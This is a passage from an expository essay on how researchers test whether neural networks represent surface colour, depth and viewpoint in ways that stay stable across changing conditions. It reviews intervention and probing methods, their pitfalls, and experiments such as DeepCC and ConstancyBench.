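If the network answers "green", the state can't merely carry the source picture's answer, which was "grey". Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs and report how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's. They rarely know in advance which directions to swap, so they use a method called distributed alignment search to learn directions for which the swaps succeed.

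Engineers can also build such a variable into a network. The model in *Latent Intrinsics Emerge from Training to Relight* (2024) computes one code for the scene in a picture and another for the lighting. It can combine the scene code from one picture with the lighting code from another to show the first scene under the second one's lighting. Its training objective explicitly penalises scene codes that change with the lighting, which an ordinary classifier's objective does not.

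### Making the network err on purpose

Harding's third criterion for representation is that a state can misrepresent. Researchers can test this by setting a state to a false value and checking whether the network makes the mistakes they would expect if the state had the proposed content.

A researcher could show a vision-language model that has a whiteness feature the white mug in the sun, and lower the feature from 5 to 1. If the later layers use the feature as the mug's whiteness, the model should call the mug dark grey, judge it darker than a white plate, and choose a dark grey saucer to match. It should still count the mugs correctly, say which side the handle is on, and recognise that the sun is shining. Lowering the feature to 3 should make the model call the mug medium grey. An equally large change in a random direction should produce none of these errors.

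Steering can also change the answer directly, so the test needs several questions. Close to a network's output, some direction raises the score of the word "grey" whatever the picture shows. Pushing activations along it would make the model call the mug grey, but we would have no reason to expect the model to choose a grey saucer when asked to pick between the left one and the right one. If the model instead began to say that the picture was taken in the shade, the feature would probably be closer to the brightness of the image than to the whiteness of the mug.

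This test examines how the later layers use the feature, not how the earlier layers set it. A feature could be 5 for a white mug in the sun and 2 for the same mug in the shade, and still cause all the predicted errors when someone changes it by hand. The network would then be using the feature as a measure of whiteness, even though the measure fails when the light changes. Showing that a constancy guides the answer therefore requires both measuring the feature under different lights and intervening on it.

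### Depth and motion inside image generators

Image generators are convenient for such tests because researchers can look for the predicted change in the output picture. An early study, *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023), examined a version of Stable Diffusion trained without any depth information. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in steps to produce a picture that fits a written prompt. Linear probes could still predict the depth of the scene from the model's activations, and separate the foreground object from the background, several steps before the object was recognisable in the picture.

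The team then tried to move the foreground object. They shifted its outline by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in pictures 512 pixels wide, and adjusted the activations in the first five steps until the probe's output matched the shifted outline. They kept the prompt and the starting noise the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median overlap between the shifted outline and the object in the finished picture was 0.69 over about 1,850 attempts, compared with 0.46 for the original picture. A similar change to the whole depth map reduced the median error relative to the shifted map from 1.02 to 0.63.

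The researchers compared their change with no change, not with an equally large change in another direction. This is a small weakness, since an arbitrary change would be unlikely to move an object to a place they had chosen. They also measured depth with another neural network, MiDaS, because a generated scene has no real depth. For the same reason, the result is limited as evidence about perception. The state guides how the model draws a scene, but there is no real scene for it to represent accurately or inaccurately.

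Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, ran a related test on three video generators, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They fitted probes to simulated videos of a rolling ball and used the probes' weights to steer new videos. They selected starting noise from which the ball would roll left, then pushed the activations towards "right" during the early steps, so any ball that rolled right did so because of the intervention. Steering towards "left" never made a ball roll right. In all three models, steering towards "right" worked more often than changing the written prompt to say that the ball rolls right, which worked in 30 percent of cases for Wan, 4 percent for Open-Sora and 1.7 percent for CogVideoX.

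The researchers could steer only the direction of rolling. Probes accurately predicted other quantities, including the strength of gravity, but they used activations averaged over many positions, and adding the same vector at every position didn't steer these quantities. When the input was fairly clean, Open-Sora's activations predicted most quantities about as well as the other models' did, yet direction was hardest to steer in Open-Sora. The models may still use information about gravity, since the researchers may not have found the right way to change it.

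Steering can fail because a property is spread over many directions in activation space. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) steered the direction of motion in the activations of video encoders and read the result with a separately trained probe. The probe's reading differed from the intended direction of motion by an average of 82.9 degrees before steering, over 50 degrees after steering with one to five directions, and 11.9 degrees with about 20. Using a new probe is a better check than reusing the old one, but it still tests only what a probe can read, not what the encoder does with that information.

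### When an accurate probe gives no control

*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) directly compares the effect of changing a network with the effect of changing the simulated world it observes. In this world, called Rayworld, two discs move in straight lines across a flat space. An observer sees a single row of 128 pixels, and a disc covers fewer pixels when it is further away. A transformer learned to predict the next row from the previous ones without being given the discs' positions.

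A linear probe recovered the discs' positions and velocities from the network with an *R*² of 0.87. The researchers then moved one disc to a new place in the simulator and tried to make the same change in the network. If the network uses the position that the probe reads, its next prediction should match what an observer would see in the changed world. They scored this on the pixels that ought to change:

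score = (error relative to the original world − error relative to the changed world) / (sum of the two errors)

A score of +1 means the prediction matches the changed world, and −1 means it matches the original one. Changing the activations along the probe's directions scored only −0.10. The probe decoded the new position exactly, but the network's prediction didn't show the disc there.

A second method worked much better. The team trained a small network to produce a layer's activations from the positions and velocities, then overwrote the layer with its output. This "inverse map" scored +0.59. So there are activations that make the network draw the moved disc, but editing along the probe's directions doesn't produce them. The researchers hypothesize that the network shifts the recent images and gradually refines a picture of the next one, without ever computing where the discs are in space.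 If so, the inverse map works because it writes a rough version of that picture into the layer.

The board game Othello gave a different result. Players place two-coloured discs and flip their opponent's, so predicting legal moves requires tracking which discs belong to whom. In a network that had learned the standard game, changing a disc along the probe's directions scored +0.82. In a simplified game without flipping, any given square always ended up the same colour. Probes recovered the board perfectly, even from an untrained network, but changing a disc this way scored −0.95. The network apparently didn't track a disc's colour separately from its square, since the square already determined the colour.

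The researchers concluded that a network is more likely to depend on the state of the world if the task leaves no simpler way to predict well. They tested this in a Rayworld with eight pixels per row by making the network predict the view from a different place each time. The network had to form its internal state before receiving the viewpoint, so the same state had to work for every viewpoint. The scores of the two methods that use probes rose from +0.21 and −0.07 to +0.55 and +0.42. The improvement disappeared when the network could access the earlier images after receiving the viewpoint. It was also smaller with 128 pixels, so the result may depend on how detailed the images are. Still, the result suggests that a network may come to use an object's position in space, a distal property, because it has to predict views from changing viewpoints.

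### How interventions can mislead

An intervention can put a network into a state that no picture would produce. The layer in the mug example might never have a whiteness of 8, and later layers may respond to it in ways that reveal little about how they normally work. Taking values from real pictures helps, but swapping them in can still create combinations that never occur, such as the light of a sunny scene with the shadows of a cloudy one.

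Whether an edited state could arise naturally matters more in some cases than in others. Brodjian and colleagues found that in one variant of Othello, the inverse map scored +0.78 for boards that could occur in a game and +0.61 for boards that couldn't. In the standard game, every method succeeded on both kinds. An edit can therefore fail for other reasons, which researchers can check by comparing results for states that could arise naturally with results for states that couldn't.

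Backup pathways can make a feature seem unimportant. Imagine two features, *A* and *B*, that both carry whiteness, and a later unit that takes the larger of the two:

| Start | Change to *A* alone | Result in the later unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White mug, *A* = 5 and *B* = 5 | *A* becomes 1 | Stays at 5 |
| Grey mug, *A* = 1 and *B* = 1 | *A* becomes 5 | Rises from 1 to 5 |

Ablating *A* for the white mug does nothing, because *B* takes over. Patching a high value into the grey mug's *A* changes the result completely. Experiments should therefore test both directions of change, and change suspected backups together. Sanghavi found signs of something similar when he copied the depth component from one picture to another at layer 8. About 76 percent of the effect on the probes remained at the next layer, but only 18 percent at layer 12. Later layers may have recomputed the depth from other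 activations, or they may have stopped carrying it in the same form.

Patching can also lead to the opposite mistake, making an unused feature look important. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this happens. Suppose that in one layer, unit 1 equals the mug's whiteness but no later unit uses it, while unit 2 affects the answer but is zero for every mug. The white mug's activations are (5, 0) and the grey mug's are (1, 0). A researcher copies the grey mug's value along the diagonal direction (1, 1) into the white mug's vector, which subtracts 2 from both units and gives (3, −2). Unit 2 is no longer zero, so the answer can change. The researcher would conclude that the network uses this direction to tell white mugs from grey ones, although whiteness normally has no effect on the answer through either unit.

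Patching the whole layer exposes the problem here, since that gives (1, 0) and leaves unit 2 at zero. Methods that search for directions along which patching succeeds are especially at risk, because such a search favors the diagonal. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov, Lange and Nanda's definition would count even some intuitively good explanations as illusions. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how the experiments trained and evaluated the directions. Their reply is a reason not to reject every direction with a dormant part, but the check against a larger patch is still just as useful.

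Several explanations can also pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to search exhaustively. They found different subnetworks that reproduced a network's behaviour, different interpretations of the same subnetwork, and different algorithms that matched the same network under intervention.

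Philosophers and interpretability researchers disagree about how serious this is. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. They compare the situation to biology, where an explanation in terms of firing neurons and one in terms of the ion channels that make them fire can both be correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue instead that a network has a unique underlying explanation. They say a faithful explanation must match the network's activations at each layer as well as its outputs.

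The comparison with biology works for explanations at different levels of detail, but not when one explanation includes an estimate of the light and a rival explanation of the same layer has no such variable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stricter standard would eliminate some rivals, but Méloux and colleagues' examples include explanations that had already passed tests on internal states. We can still show that a network uses the colour of the light, without a unique explanation of the whole network, if every explanation that passes the tests contains a state that varies with the light and affects the answer accordingly.

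The most general objection is that a sufficiently flexible mapping between a network's states and an algorithm's variables can match any network to any algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this under fairly mild assumptions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. In one experiment, they achieved perfect scores on interchange interventions with language models whose weights were still random and which couldn't do the task. In such a case, the mapping performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

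Allowing only simple mappings, such as linear ones, would help, but it assumes that networks store variables in a simple form, which is part of what researchers want to find out. It would also have ruled out the inverse map in Rayworld, which was a small neural network and did find a way to control the prediction. That map was less open to the objection than most, because it was trained only to reproduce the network's usual activations and never to make an edit succeed. When a mapping is trained on successful swaps, researchers can test it on new kinds of picture and, as with probes, repeat the procedure on an untrained network.

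## Surface colour under changing light

Colour is a convenient property for testing constancy because computer graphics can produce thousands of pictures of one surface in different lights, with the surface's true colour known in each. Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, used such pictures to train networks to identify the colour of a surface instead of the kind of object. The possible answers were 1,600 Munsell chips, which are standard colour samples arranged by hue, lightness and strength of colour. Each picture showed an object floating in a simple room with six coloured patches on the back wall. The object had the reflectance of one chip, which the network had to identify.

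The team rendered every chip in 279 natural lights, which gave 446,400 pictures. A second set of the same size used only D65, a standard daylight. They trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on each set, and called those trained under varied light DeepCC and those trained under fixed light Deep65. The network has three convolutional layers, two fully connected layers, and an output layer with one unit per chip.

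DeepCC couldn't do well just by matching pixel colours, because a change of light often altered an object's colour in the image by more than the difference between two neighbouring chips. In CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances correspond roughly to equally visible differences, the natural lights varied with a standard deviation of 8.55 units, while neighbouring chips are typically 7.3 units apart. People can just notice a difference of about 2.3 units. On new pictures with similar lights, DeepCC still chose exactly the right chip 76 percent of the time. Deep65 scored 86 percent in its single light, and guessing would score 0.06 percent.

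### The colour constancy index

Accuracy treats a near miss as a complete failure. The colour constancy index instead compares the size of the error with the size of the problem:

index = 1 − error / shift

The shift is the distance between the surface's colour under the test light and its colour under neutral daylight. The error is the distance between the chip the network chose and the correct one. If the light shifts a surface's colour by 10 units and the network's answer is 2.5 units off, the index is 1 − 2.5/10 = 0.75. A perfect answer scores 1. A system that ignores the light makes an error as large as the shift and scores 0. A larger error makes the index negative. The index is rather coarse for a single picture here, since choosing a chip 7.3 units away when the shift is 10 already lowers it to 0.27.

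The main test used 330 of the chips and four new lights (yellow, blue, red and green), each 10 units from neutral. DeepCC's median accuracy was 80 percent, and its index was above 0.83 in 75 percent of cases. Deep65 had a median accuracy of zero and mostly negative indices. Both models had the same architecture and were trained on the same chips and shapes, so the difference came from the variety of training lights.

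That variety also affected which lights DeepCC handled best. Its average index was 0.86 under the yellow light and 0.64 under the red one. Natural daylight varies mainly between blue and yellow, so the red and green lights were less like those in the training set. People are similarly less likely to notice a change of light between blue and yellow than one between green and red. The network's result suggests that exposure to natural light could be enough to cause this bias.

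Flachot and colleagues call DeepCC's performance "supra-human", which is debatable. Human constancy indices depend heavily on the task. When people adjust flat patches on a small screen until they match, constancy is between 13 and 50 percent, according to *Color constancy in real-world settings* (2024). *Specular highlights improve color constancy when other cues are weakened* (2020) cites averages of 0.65 to 0.81 for rendered three-dimensional scenes, and *Colour Calibration of a Head Mounted Display for Colour Vision Research Using Virtual Reality* (2021) cites figures above 90 percent for real scenes. DeepCC's index of 0.83 is high for a rendered scene, but the model had trained on hundreds of thousands of pictures of this room.

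### A misleading room

To find out what DeepCC relied on, the team changed the object's surroundings without retraining the network. In the first test, they removed the six patches. In the second, they gave the patches the colours they would have under neutral light, while the rest of the room kept the test light. In the third, they cut out the object and pasted it into the same room under neutral light. The table compares the results with those of older methods, which estimate the colour of the light and divide every pixel by the estimate.

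| | Median accuracy | Median error | Median index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepCC, normal room | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| DeepCC, patches removed | 40% | 3.3 | 0.62 |
| DeepCC, patches as under neutral light | 25% | 5.6 | 0.22 |
| DeepCC, whole room under neutral light | 0% | 11.4 | −0.46 |
| Grey-World | | 4.6 | 0.48 |
| Division by the true light | | 2.9 | 0.65 |
| No correction | | 9.4 | 0 |

The patches helped DeepCC. On average, hiding only the red one lowered accuracy by 9.9 percentage points, and hiding the white one lowered it by 0.1. The effect varied among the ten copies, even though they had the same architecture and training pictures. Hiding the red patch lowered one copy's accuracy by 22 points and another's by 2.3. Three larger standard networks, including ResNet-50, did better than DeepCC and barely used the patches.

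In the neutral room, every architecture's median accuracy fell to zero. DeepCC's median error was 11.4, nearly the same as Deep65's 11.3 on the same pictures and slightly larger than that of a method that makes no correction. We would expect this if DeepCC normally uses the room to estimate how the light affects the object. When the room looks neutral, the network attributes the colour of the light to the object's surface.

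*Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy* (Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reports tests with objects pasted into rooms under many different lights. The network's errors tended to be larger when the object's original light differed more from the room's (correlation 0.59). If the pasting alone had confused the network, there would be no reason for its errors to grow with this difference. However, these measures record only the size of an error. If an object under pink light is pasted into a neutral room, the network should choose a chip that is too pink, but a chip equally far off towards green would give the same index. Reporting the direction of the errors would make the evidence considerably stronger.

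Some of DeepCC's advantage over the older methods may come from the scoring. Grey-World assumes that the average colour of a scene is grey and treats any departure from grey as the colour of the light. Even dividing by the true light scores only 0.65, because one correction for the whole picture ignores local effects such as light that bounces off a wall onto the object. The team concluded that DeepCC had learned something better than a single global correction. But DeepCC chooses from a list of chips, so a small internal error doesn't affect its score if it still picks the right one, whereas even small errors count against the older methods. An estimate 2.9 units off would often still be closest to the right chip, since neighbouring chips are typically 7.3 units apart.

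Another question is which features of the room the networks use. Programs that simulate rays of light leave faint noise in a picture, and the noise varies with the local lighting. Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2024) set out to test whether networks that estimate reflectance rely on this noise or on natural cues such as shadows and shading. The pasting test can't distinguish between these possibilities, because each new room has its own noise. The patch tests are better evidence that DeepCC uses visible colours.

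### The same ability with a different code

The team fitted a linear probe to each of DeepCC's five layers, using the pictures with varied light, and tested the probes under the four new lights. The index rose almost steadily from the first layer to the last. Removing the patches made no clear difference to the probes on the first two layers, but lowered the index from the third layer onwards. Constancy therefore built up gradually across the network, whereas many physiologists emphasise early mechanisms in the eye and the first visual area of the brain.

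The team then used a similarity analysis to compare each layer's arrangement of the chips with that of the Munsell system, which is based on human judgements. They calculated the distances between a layer's responses to different chips, reduced them to three dimensions, and rotated the result to fit Munsell's hue, lightness and strength of colour as closely as possible. The fit explained 63 percent of the variance in DeepCC's first layer and 91 percent in its fourth. The training objective did not require this similarity, since it penalised choosing a neighbouring chip as much as a completely different colour. Some similarity was present from the start, as the simulated responses of the eye's colour receptors already gave a fit of 66 percent, but in untrained networks the fit got worse from layer to layer.

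The other architectures identified surface colours more accurately than DeepCC, yet none had a layer whose fit to the Munsell arrangement was above 53 percent. One of them, ResCC, was a small residual network with about a sixth as many connections as DeepCC. In its last layer, three dimensions accounted for only 54 percent of the differences between chips, so the layer was using more than three.

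Human-like constancy therefore doesn't show that a network encodes colour the way people perceive it. The network with the more human-like code did worst on the task. A good fit to human perception also doesn't guarantee that a feature is stable across lights, because the team averaged each layer's responses to a chip over five lights before comparing the chips. A unit whose response to every chip changed with the light could still put the averages in the right order. The probes are better evidence of constancy, since a single set of weights had to work in every light.

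### People and a network choose a lizard

Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner (2026), in *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model*, compared a network with people on the same task. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, 20 people memorised a grey lizard under neutral light, ten of them in an office and ten in a landscape. The light then changed, and after a minute they had to find the same lizard among five:

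- One had the same reflectance as the original.
- One sent the same light to the eye as the original had under neutral light.
- Two had colours between these.
- One lay beyond the reflectance match, for people who overcorrect.

The index is 100 percent for someone who always picks the first lizard and zero for someone who always picks the second. Between these extremes, it agrees with the earlier formula. If the first two lizards are 10 units apart and a person's preferred match is 2.5 units from the first, the index is (10 − 2.5)/10, or 75 percent.

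The network predicts a reflectance for every pixel. To test it on the task, the researchers averaged its predictions over each lizard and worked out which colour of lizard it would have represented as grey. They had pre-trained the network on other rendered scenes, then trained its second half on ordinary pictures of the office and the landscape, so high constancy in those scenes is unsurprising. The pictures from which the researchers removed cues are a more interesting test, because the network had no training on them.

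They removed cues in four ways. They placed the lizards on a leaf whose colour in the image stayed the same in every light, added a bright object that always looked white, added objects whose colours offset the light, or changed the reflectances of things already in the scene so that their average colour offset the light. The table shows how many percentage points the index fell.

| Change to the scene | People, office | Network, office | People, landscape | Network, landscape |
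| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaf of constant colour | 24 | 17 | 14 | 16 |
| Constant white object | 8 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Added objects | 23 | 37 | 14 | 64 |
| Changed reflectances | 76 | 87 | 73 | 78 |

Changing the reflectances had by far the largest effect on both people and the network. The two differed most clearly when objects were added to the landscape, which lowered the index by 14 points for people and 64 for the network. The researchers warn that the network's index is unstable in this condition, because it predicted nearly the same colour for several lizards. In a second experiment with leaves of four colours, people did worse in the office when the light's colour was opposite to the leaf's. The network was largely unaffected in the office, although it resembled people in the landscape.

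The network scored 0.76 on a measure of agreement with people, where 1 means that a model agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. The best of the older methods scored about 0.57. But in the office, two older methods correlated with human performance almost as well as the network did (0.76 and 0.77 compared with 0.79), and the network was clearly ahead only in the landscape. So the results support a broad resemblance between the network and people, but only weakly support the idea that they judge surface colour by similar means.

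Research on lightness, the black-to-white dimension of surface colour, gives another reason for caution. *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy differently than human observers* (2026) also removed cues from rendered scenes. When contrast with the immediate surroundings became uninformative, people's lightness constancy got much worse, but the network's did not change. Removing shading or shadows hardly affected people. The network's constancy was high, and higher than people's, but it depended on different cues.

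### Constancy without an estimate of the light

People can often tell which surface is which under a new light, but their estimates of the light itself are variable and inaccurate. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues infer from such experiments that colour constancy may not require estimating the light explicitly. They suggest that people rely on relations between surfaces, which change little when the light changes, and that their network does the same, since it predicts reflectance directly.

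People's poor reports of the light conflict with the traditional idea that the visual system estimates the light and discounts it. In *Human color constancy based on the geometry of color distributions*, Morimoto, Kusuyama and colleagues (2021) start from that idea and test a hypothesis about how people estimate the light from the range of colours in a scene. Poor reports don't refute the traditional idea, because a visual system can use quantities that people can't report, such as the differences between the two eyes' images.

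DeepCC outputs only a chip, and the lizard network outputs only reflectances, but either could compute the colour of the light along the way. Their behaviour may not reveal whether they do. Suppose the walls of a room always reflect half the light, and an object reflects 40 percent of red light and 20 percent of blue. The room's light has a strength of 120 in red and 80 in blue, and the neutral room's light has a strength of 100 in both. One method estimates the room's light from the wall, then divides the light reflected by the object by that estimate. Another divides the light reflected by the object by the light reflected by the wall.

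| | Own room (red, blue) | Pasted into the neutral room (red, blue) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light from the object | 48, 16 | 48, 16 |
| Light from the wall | 60, 40 | 50, 50 |
| Estimate of the light (wall / 0.5) | 120, 80 | 100, 100 |
| Object / estimated light | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.48, 0.16 |
| Object / wall | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.96, 0.32 |

The last row is always twice the row above it. A network could therefore learn to give the same chip the same name by either method, and both would make the same mistake in the neutral room. But the second method doesn't need an internal state that represents the light. A filter at the object's edge could compute the ratio in one step by subtracting logarithms, since log 48 − log 60 = log 0.8. As long as the walls keep their reflectance, we couldn't tell from pictures of this room which method a network uses.

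Heidari-Gorji and colleagues offer some indirect evidence, because a network trained to correct pictures for mixed lighting resembled people much less than their own network did. But that network was not trained on the office or the landscape, so the difference might come from the training pictures rather than from estimating the light.

### Does DeepCC represent surface colour?

By Harding's criteria, there is good evidence that the networks carry information about surface colour. The probes passed the stricter kind of test, which used lights that were absent from the probes' own training pictures. The team did not apply the probes to untrained networks, but the results are unlikely to come merely from traces of the pixels, since ignoring the light gives an index of zero.

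Misrepresentation is easier to define for DeepCC than for an ordinary classifier. It is trained to identify a surface's reflectance, so we don't have to derive a standard of correctness from some other task. When it assigns a pinkish chip to a grey object under pink light, it is wrong by the standard used to train it. Like the robot's mistake under the unusual lamp, this error comes from misleading conditions rather than a malfunction. Such conditions also cause many human illusions, and some networks share these illusions. *A deep convolutional neural network trained to infer surface reflectance is deceived* (Patel, Flachot and colleagues, 2023) reports that a network of this kind falls for some lightness illusions. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can Be Deceived by Visual Illusions* (Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues, 2019) found that networks trained for colour constancy can reproduce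 human responses to illusions. However, the network tested in *An intrinsic image network evaluated as a model of human lightness perception* (Murray, Brainard and colleagues) did not account for several human illusions, and it failed on unfamiliar kinds of picture.

It is harder to say whether these networks represent reflectance or only how a surface relates to its surroundings. DeepCC's room cannot distinguish the two, because the walls and patches never change their reflectance. The lizard experiment separated them by changing the reflectances around the lizard, and the network's constancy collapsed. This resembles the case of the white paper on a paler surround, where the ratio changed but the paper did not. The test was severe because the researchers chose the new reflectances to hide the colour of the light. People's constancy collapsed too, so if the collapse shows that the network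 represents only relations, it seems to show the same about people. Alternatively, both may represent reflectance but get it wrong when their usual evidence misleads them. For the network, the training objective favours this second description.

DeepCC's architecture helps answer whether the network uses information about surface colour. Its output layer scores each chip with a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it, and no connection bypasses that layer. The network usually names the chip correctly, so it must be using information about surface colour in that layer. This applies to the layer as a whole, and doesn't show that any particular feature is constant or how the earlier layers allow for the light. Flachot and colleagues say the mechanism "remains unclear".

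Changing the room can't fill this gap because it intervenes only on the picture. It shows that something about the room affects the answer, but the effect could pass through an estimate of the light, many local ratios, or both. Studies of other systems have intervened more directly, by changing the system itself. *GAN Dissection* (2018) searched an image generator for small sets of units with a large average effect on a kind of object. Setting the units for trees to zero removed trees from the generated picture, and activating them at chosen places made trees appear. In monkeys, damage to V4, an area of the visual cortex, impairs colour constancy, according to a study by Wild and colleagues (1985) that Flachot and colleagues cite. According to the study's title, V4 is not important for telling wavelengths apart.

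Nobody seems to have published a comparable intervention on a network trained for colour constancy. The closest is the relighting model described earlier, which combines the scene from one picture with the lighting from another, but its designers trained it to separate the two. A researcher could look for a direction in DeepCC's activations that varies with the light but not with the chip, then replace its value with the one from a picture in neutral light. If DeepCC estimates the light and discounts it, it should then give a grey object under pink light the same wrong name as when the object is pasted into a neutral room. If DeepCC relies on local ratios, a probe might still find such a direction, but changing it should have little effect on the answer.

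## Shape, size and depth under changing views

Moving a camera usually changes a picture more than changing the light does. If someone photographs a mug from across the room and then from above, the mug's height in the image changes and its rim turns from a narrow ellipse into a circle.

*Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 155 models on constancy for shape, colour and size. Its test, ConstancyBench, has 253 items (236 according to the abstract), mostly photographs and videos, with some pictures from classic psychology experiments. Accuracy rose with the number of parameters, as shown in the table.

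| | Average accuracy | Gain from ten times as many parameters | Variation explained by model size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 0.72 | 10 points | 11% |
| Colour | 0.59 | 10 points | 10% |
| Size | 0.58 | 13 points | 31% |

Over the whole test, the fitted line predicts an accuracy of 0.58 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.70 for one with 70 billion. Model size explains only 28 percent of the variation in accuracy between models. Sun and colleagues describe a steep gain in size constancy beyond about 10 to 13 billion parameters, which they compare to a phase transition. Their regression can't confirm this, because it fits a straight line to the logarithm of model size and a straight line has no threshold.

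The strongest models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored above 0.90, while some small open models scored below 0.20. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and no ConstancyBench results for models released in 2026 appear to be public. The averages are therefore a poor guide to what the best current systems can do.

### What a correct answer leaves open

Sun and colleagues ask whether the models have functional constancy, which they define as "genuine invariance to physical transformations", or only correlational constancy, a by-product of what the training data covered. They leave the question open, and could not have answered it with their accuracy scores.

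Suppose a picture shows two posts, each two metres tall, at distances of four and eight metres. By the camera formula given earlier, with *f* set to 1, their images have heights of 0.5 and 0.25. One model estimates each post's distance and multiplies it by the image height, which gives 0.5 × 4 = 2 and 0.25 × 8 = 2. Another has learned that when a picture shows two similar objects at different distances, the answer is usually "the same size". Both models answer correctly. If a 1.5-metre post replaces the far one, its image has a height of 0.1875. The first model calculates 0.1875 × 8 = 1.5 and answers that the far post is shorter, but the second still answers "the same size".

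Varied pictures can therefore expose a crude shortcut. But a third model might compare each post's height in the image with the distance from its base to the horizon, as in Gibson's account, without estimating how far away the post is. On level ground, this model would give the same answers as the first one. To tell them apart, researchers would need to use pictures in which the ground isn't level or examine the models' internal representations.

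The distinction also confuses where constancy comes from with how far it extends. If a model learned to estimate distance from the statistics of photographs, its constancy would be a by-product of its data and would still hold when objects move. It is more useful to ask under which conditions the constancy holds and which internal states it depends on.

Sun and colleagues suggest that early layers produce shape constancy, while colour and size constancy require combining information from the whole scene. This is possible, but they measured only the models' answers and did not examine the layers. A model can also call a tilted plate "round" because it recognises a plate and plates are usually round, much as models answered many MMMU-Pro questions without seeing the images.

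### What encoders carry about depth and viewpoint

Probes show more directly what an image encoder makes available. El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, kept the encoders' weights fixed and trained probes to estimate the distance to each point in a picture and which way the surface faced there. For indoor scenes, the probe on the large DINOv2 encoder estimated 95 percent of distances to within a factor of 1.25, compared with 52 percent for the large CLIP encoder. It estimated the surface's direction to within 11.25 degrees at 64 percent of points, compared with 28 percent for CLIP.

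The probe was a small convolutional network that read several layers at once, so it may have computed some of the depth itself. It can't have computed all of it, since the same kind of probe did badly on CLIP, where it seems to have learned little more than that floors are close. DINOv2's makers had used this collection of indoor scenes, among others, to select the model's training images, which gave it an advantage. But it also led on a separate collection of objects.

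Distance from the camera is a fact about the surroundings, but a feature that tracks it has to change whenever the camera moves. To look for stability, El Banani and colleagues took two photographs of the same object from different directions. For locations in one photograph, they found the location in the other with the most similar activations, and checked whether both showed the same point on the object. The table gives the percentage of correct matches, by the angle between the two views. (SAM is a model that outlines the objects in a picture.)

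| Encoder | 0–30° | 30–60° | 60–90° | 90–120° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2, large | 92 | 72 | 49 | 35 |
| SAM, large | 91 | 60 | 28 | 14 |
| Stable Diffusion | 91 | 59 | 26 | 11 |

Two views share less of an object's surface as the angle between them grows, so some drop in accuracy was inevitable. But this shrinking overlap doesn't explain why three encoders with similar accuracy at small angles differ so much at large ones.

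When the viewpoint changed a lot between pictures of a chair, Stable Diffusion confused one leg with another, or one corner of the seat with another, but seldom a leg with a seat. Its features seem to combine the kind of part with its position in the picture, as in "the chair leg on the right". Such a feature matches the same leg after a small camera movement, but a different leg from the other side of the chair. El Banani and colleagues suggest that the encoders may have separate descriptions for separate views, as some theories propose for human shape perception.

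Matching has since improved. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) presents encoders whose matching error stays low and nearly constant even at extreme angles, where the comparison encoders' error grows.

However, good matching does not show that an encoder represents three-dimensional structure. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared matching with the results of three-dimensional probes. Among video generators of one type, models that matched points better also did better on the probes. But DINOv2 and the video encoder V-JEPA matched points very well and did much worse on the probes. This is compatible with DINOv2's good depth results, because those concerned single pictures, whereas Huang and colleagues found it weak on global three-dimensional properties. A feature that responds to the spout of a teapot could match spouts across many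 views without encoding where the spout is or which way it points.

### Can an encoder recover the camera's movement?

An encoder could also keep track of viewpoint by changing in a regular way as the camera moves, which would make its features equivariant. Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *SeeSE3*, tested this with videos of still rooms. Six numbers describe how a camera moves between two frames, three for its change of position and three for its rotation. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the encoder's vectors for the two frames, the simplest regular relation would be

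camera movement = *W*(*z*₂ − *z*₁)

with the same matrix *W* throughout the room. Encoders generally failed this test. DINOv2 had an *R*² of −0.28, so its predictions were worse than guessing the average movement every time. The team then trained a small network, φ, to transform each vector separately before the subtraction:

camera movement = *W*(φ(*z*₂) − φ(*z*₁))

This raised DINOv2's average *R*² across three rooms to about 0.65. The score for raw pixels stayed strongly negative, so φ was relying on something the encoder had computed.

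Chen and colleagues conclude that an observer that never moves can discover the structure of space, up to a transformation that a simple network can undo. The three rooms make this look easier than it is. Across 707 rooms from the same collection, the *R*² for DINOv2 was above zero in 31 percent and above 0.3 in only 3 percent. In a smaller collection with more accurate camera positions, it was above 0.3 in five of ten scenes, so errors in the recorded positions may explain some of the failures. Training φ on more rooms also improved its results on unfamiliar ones.

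The distance the camera had moved was harder to recover reliably than its rotation. The image of a mug changes in the same way if the camera moves twice as far and the mug is twice as large and twice as far away, so a system has to rely on what it has learned about the usual sizes of things. The standard DINOv2 encoder, trained on 142 million images, supported good estimates of the distance moved (*R*² of 0.60), but none of the versions that the team trained on a single video did. Size constancy in photographs involves the same ambiguity and probably requires the same kind of knowledge.

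### Matching shapes as well as people do

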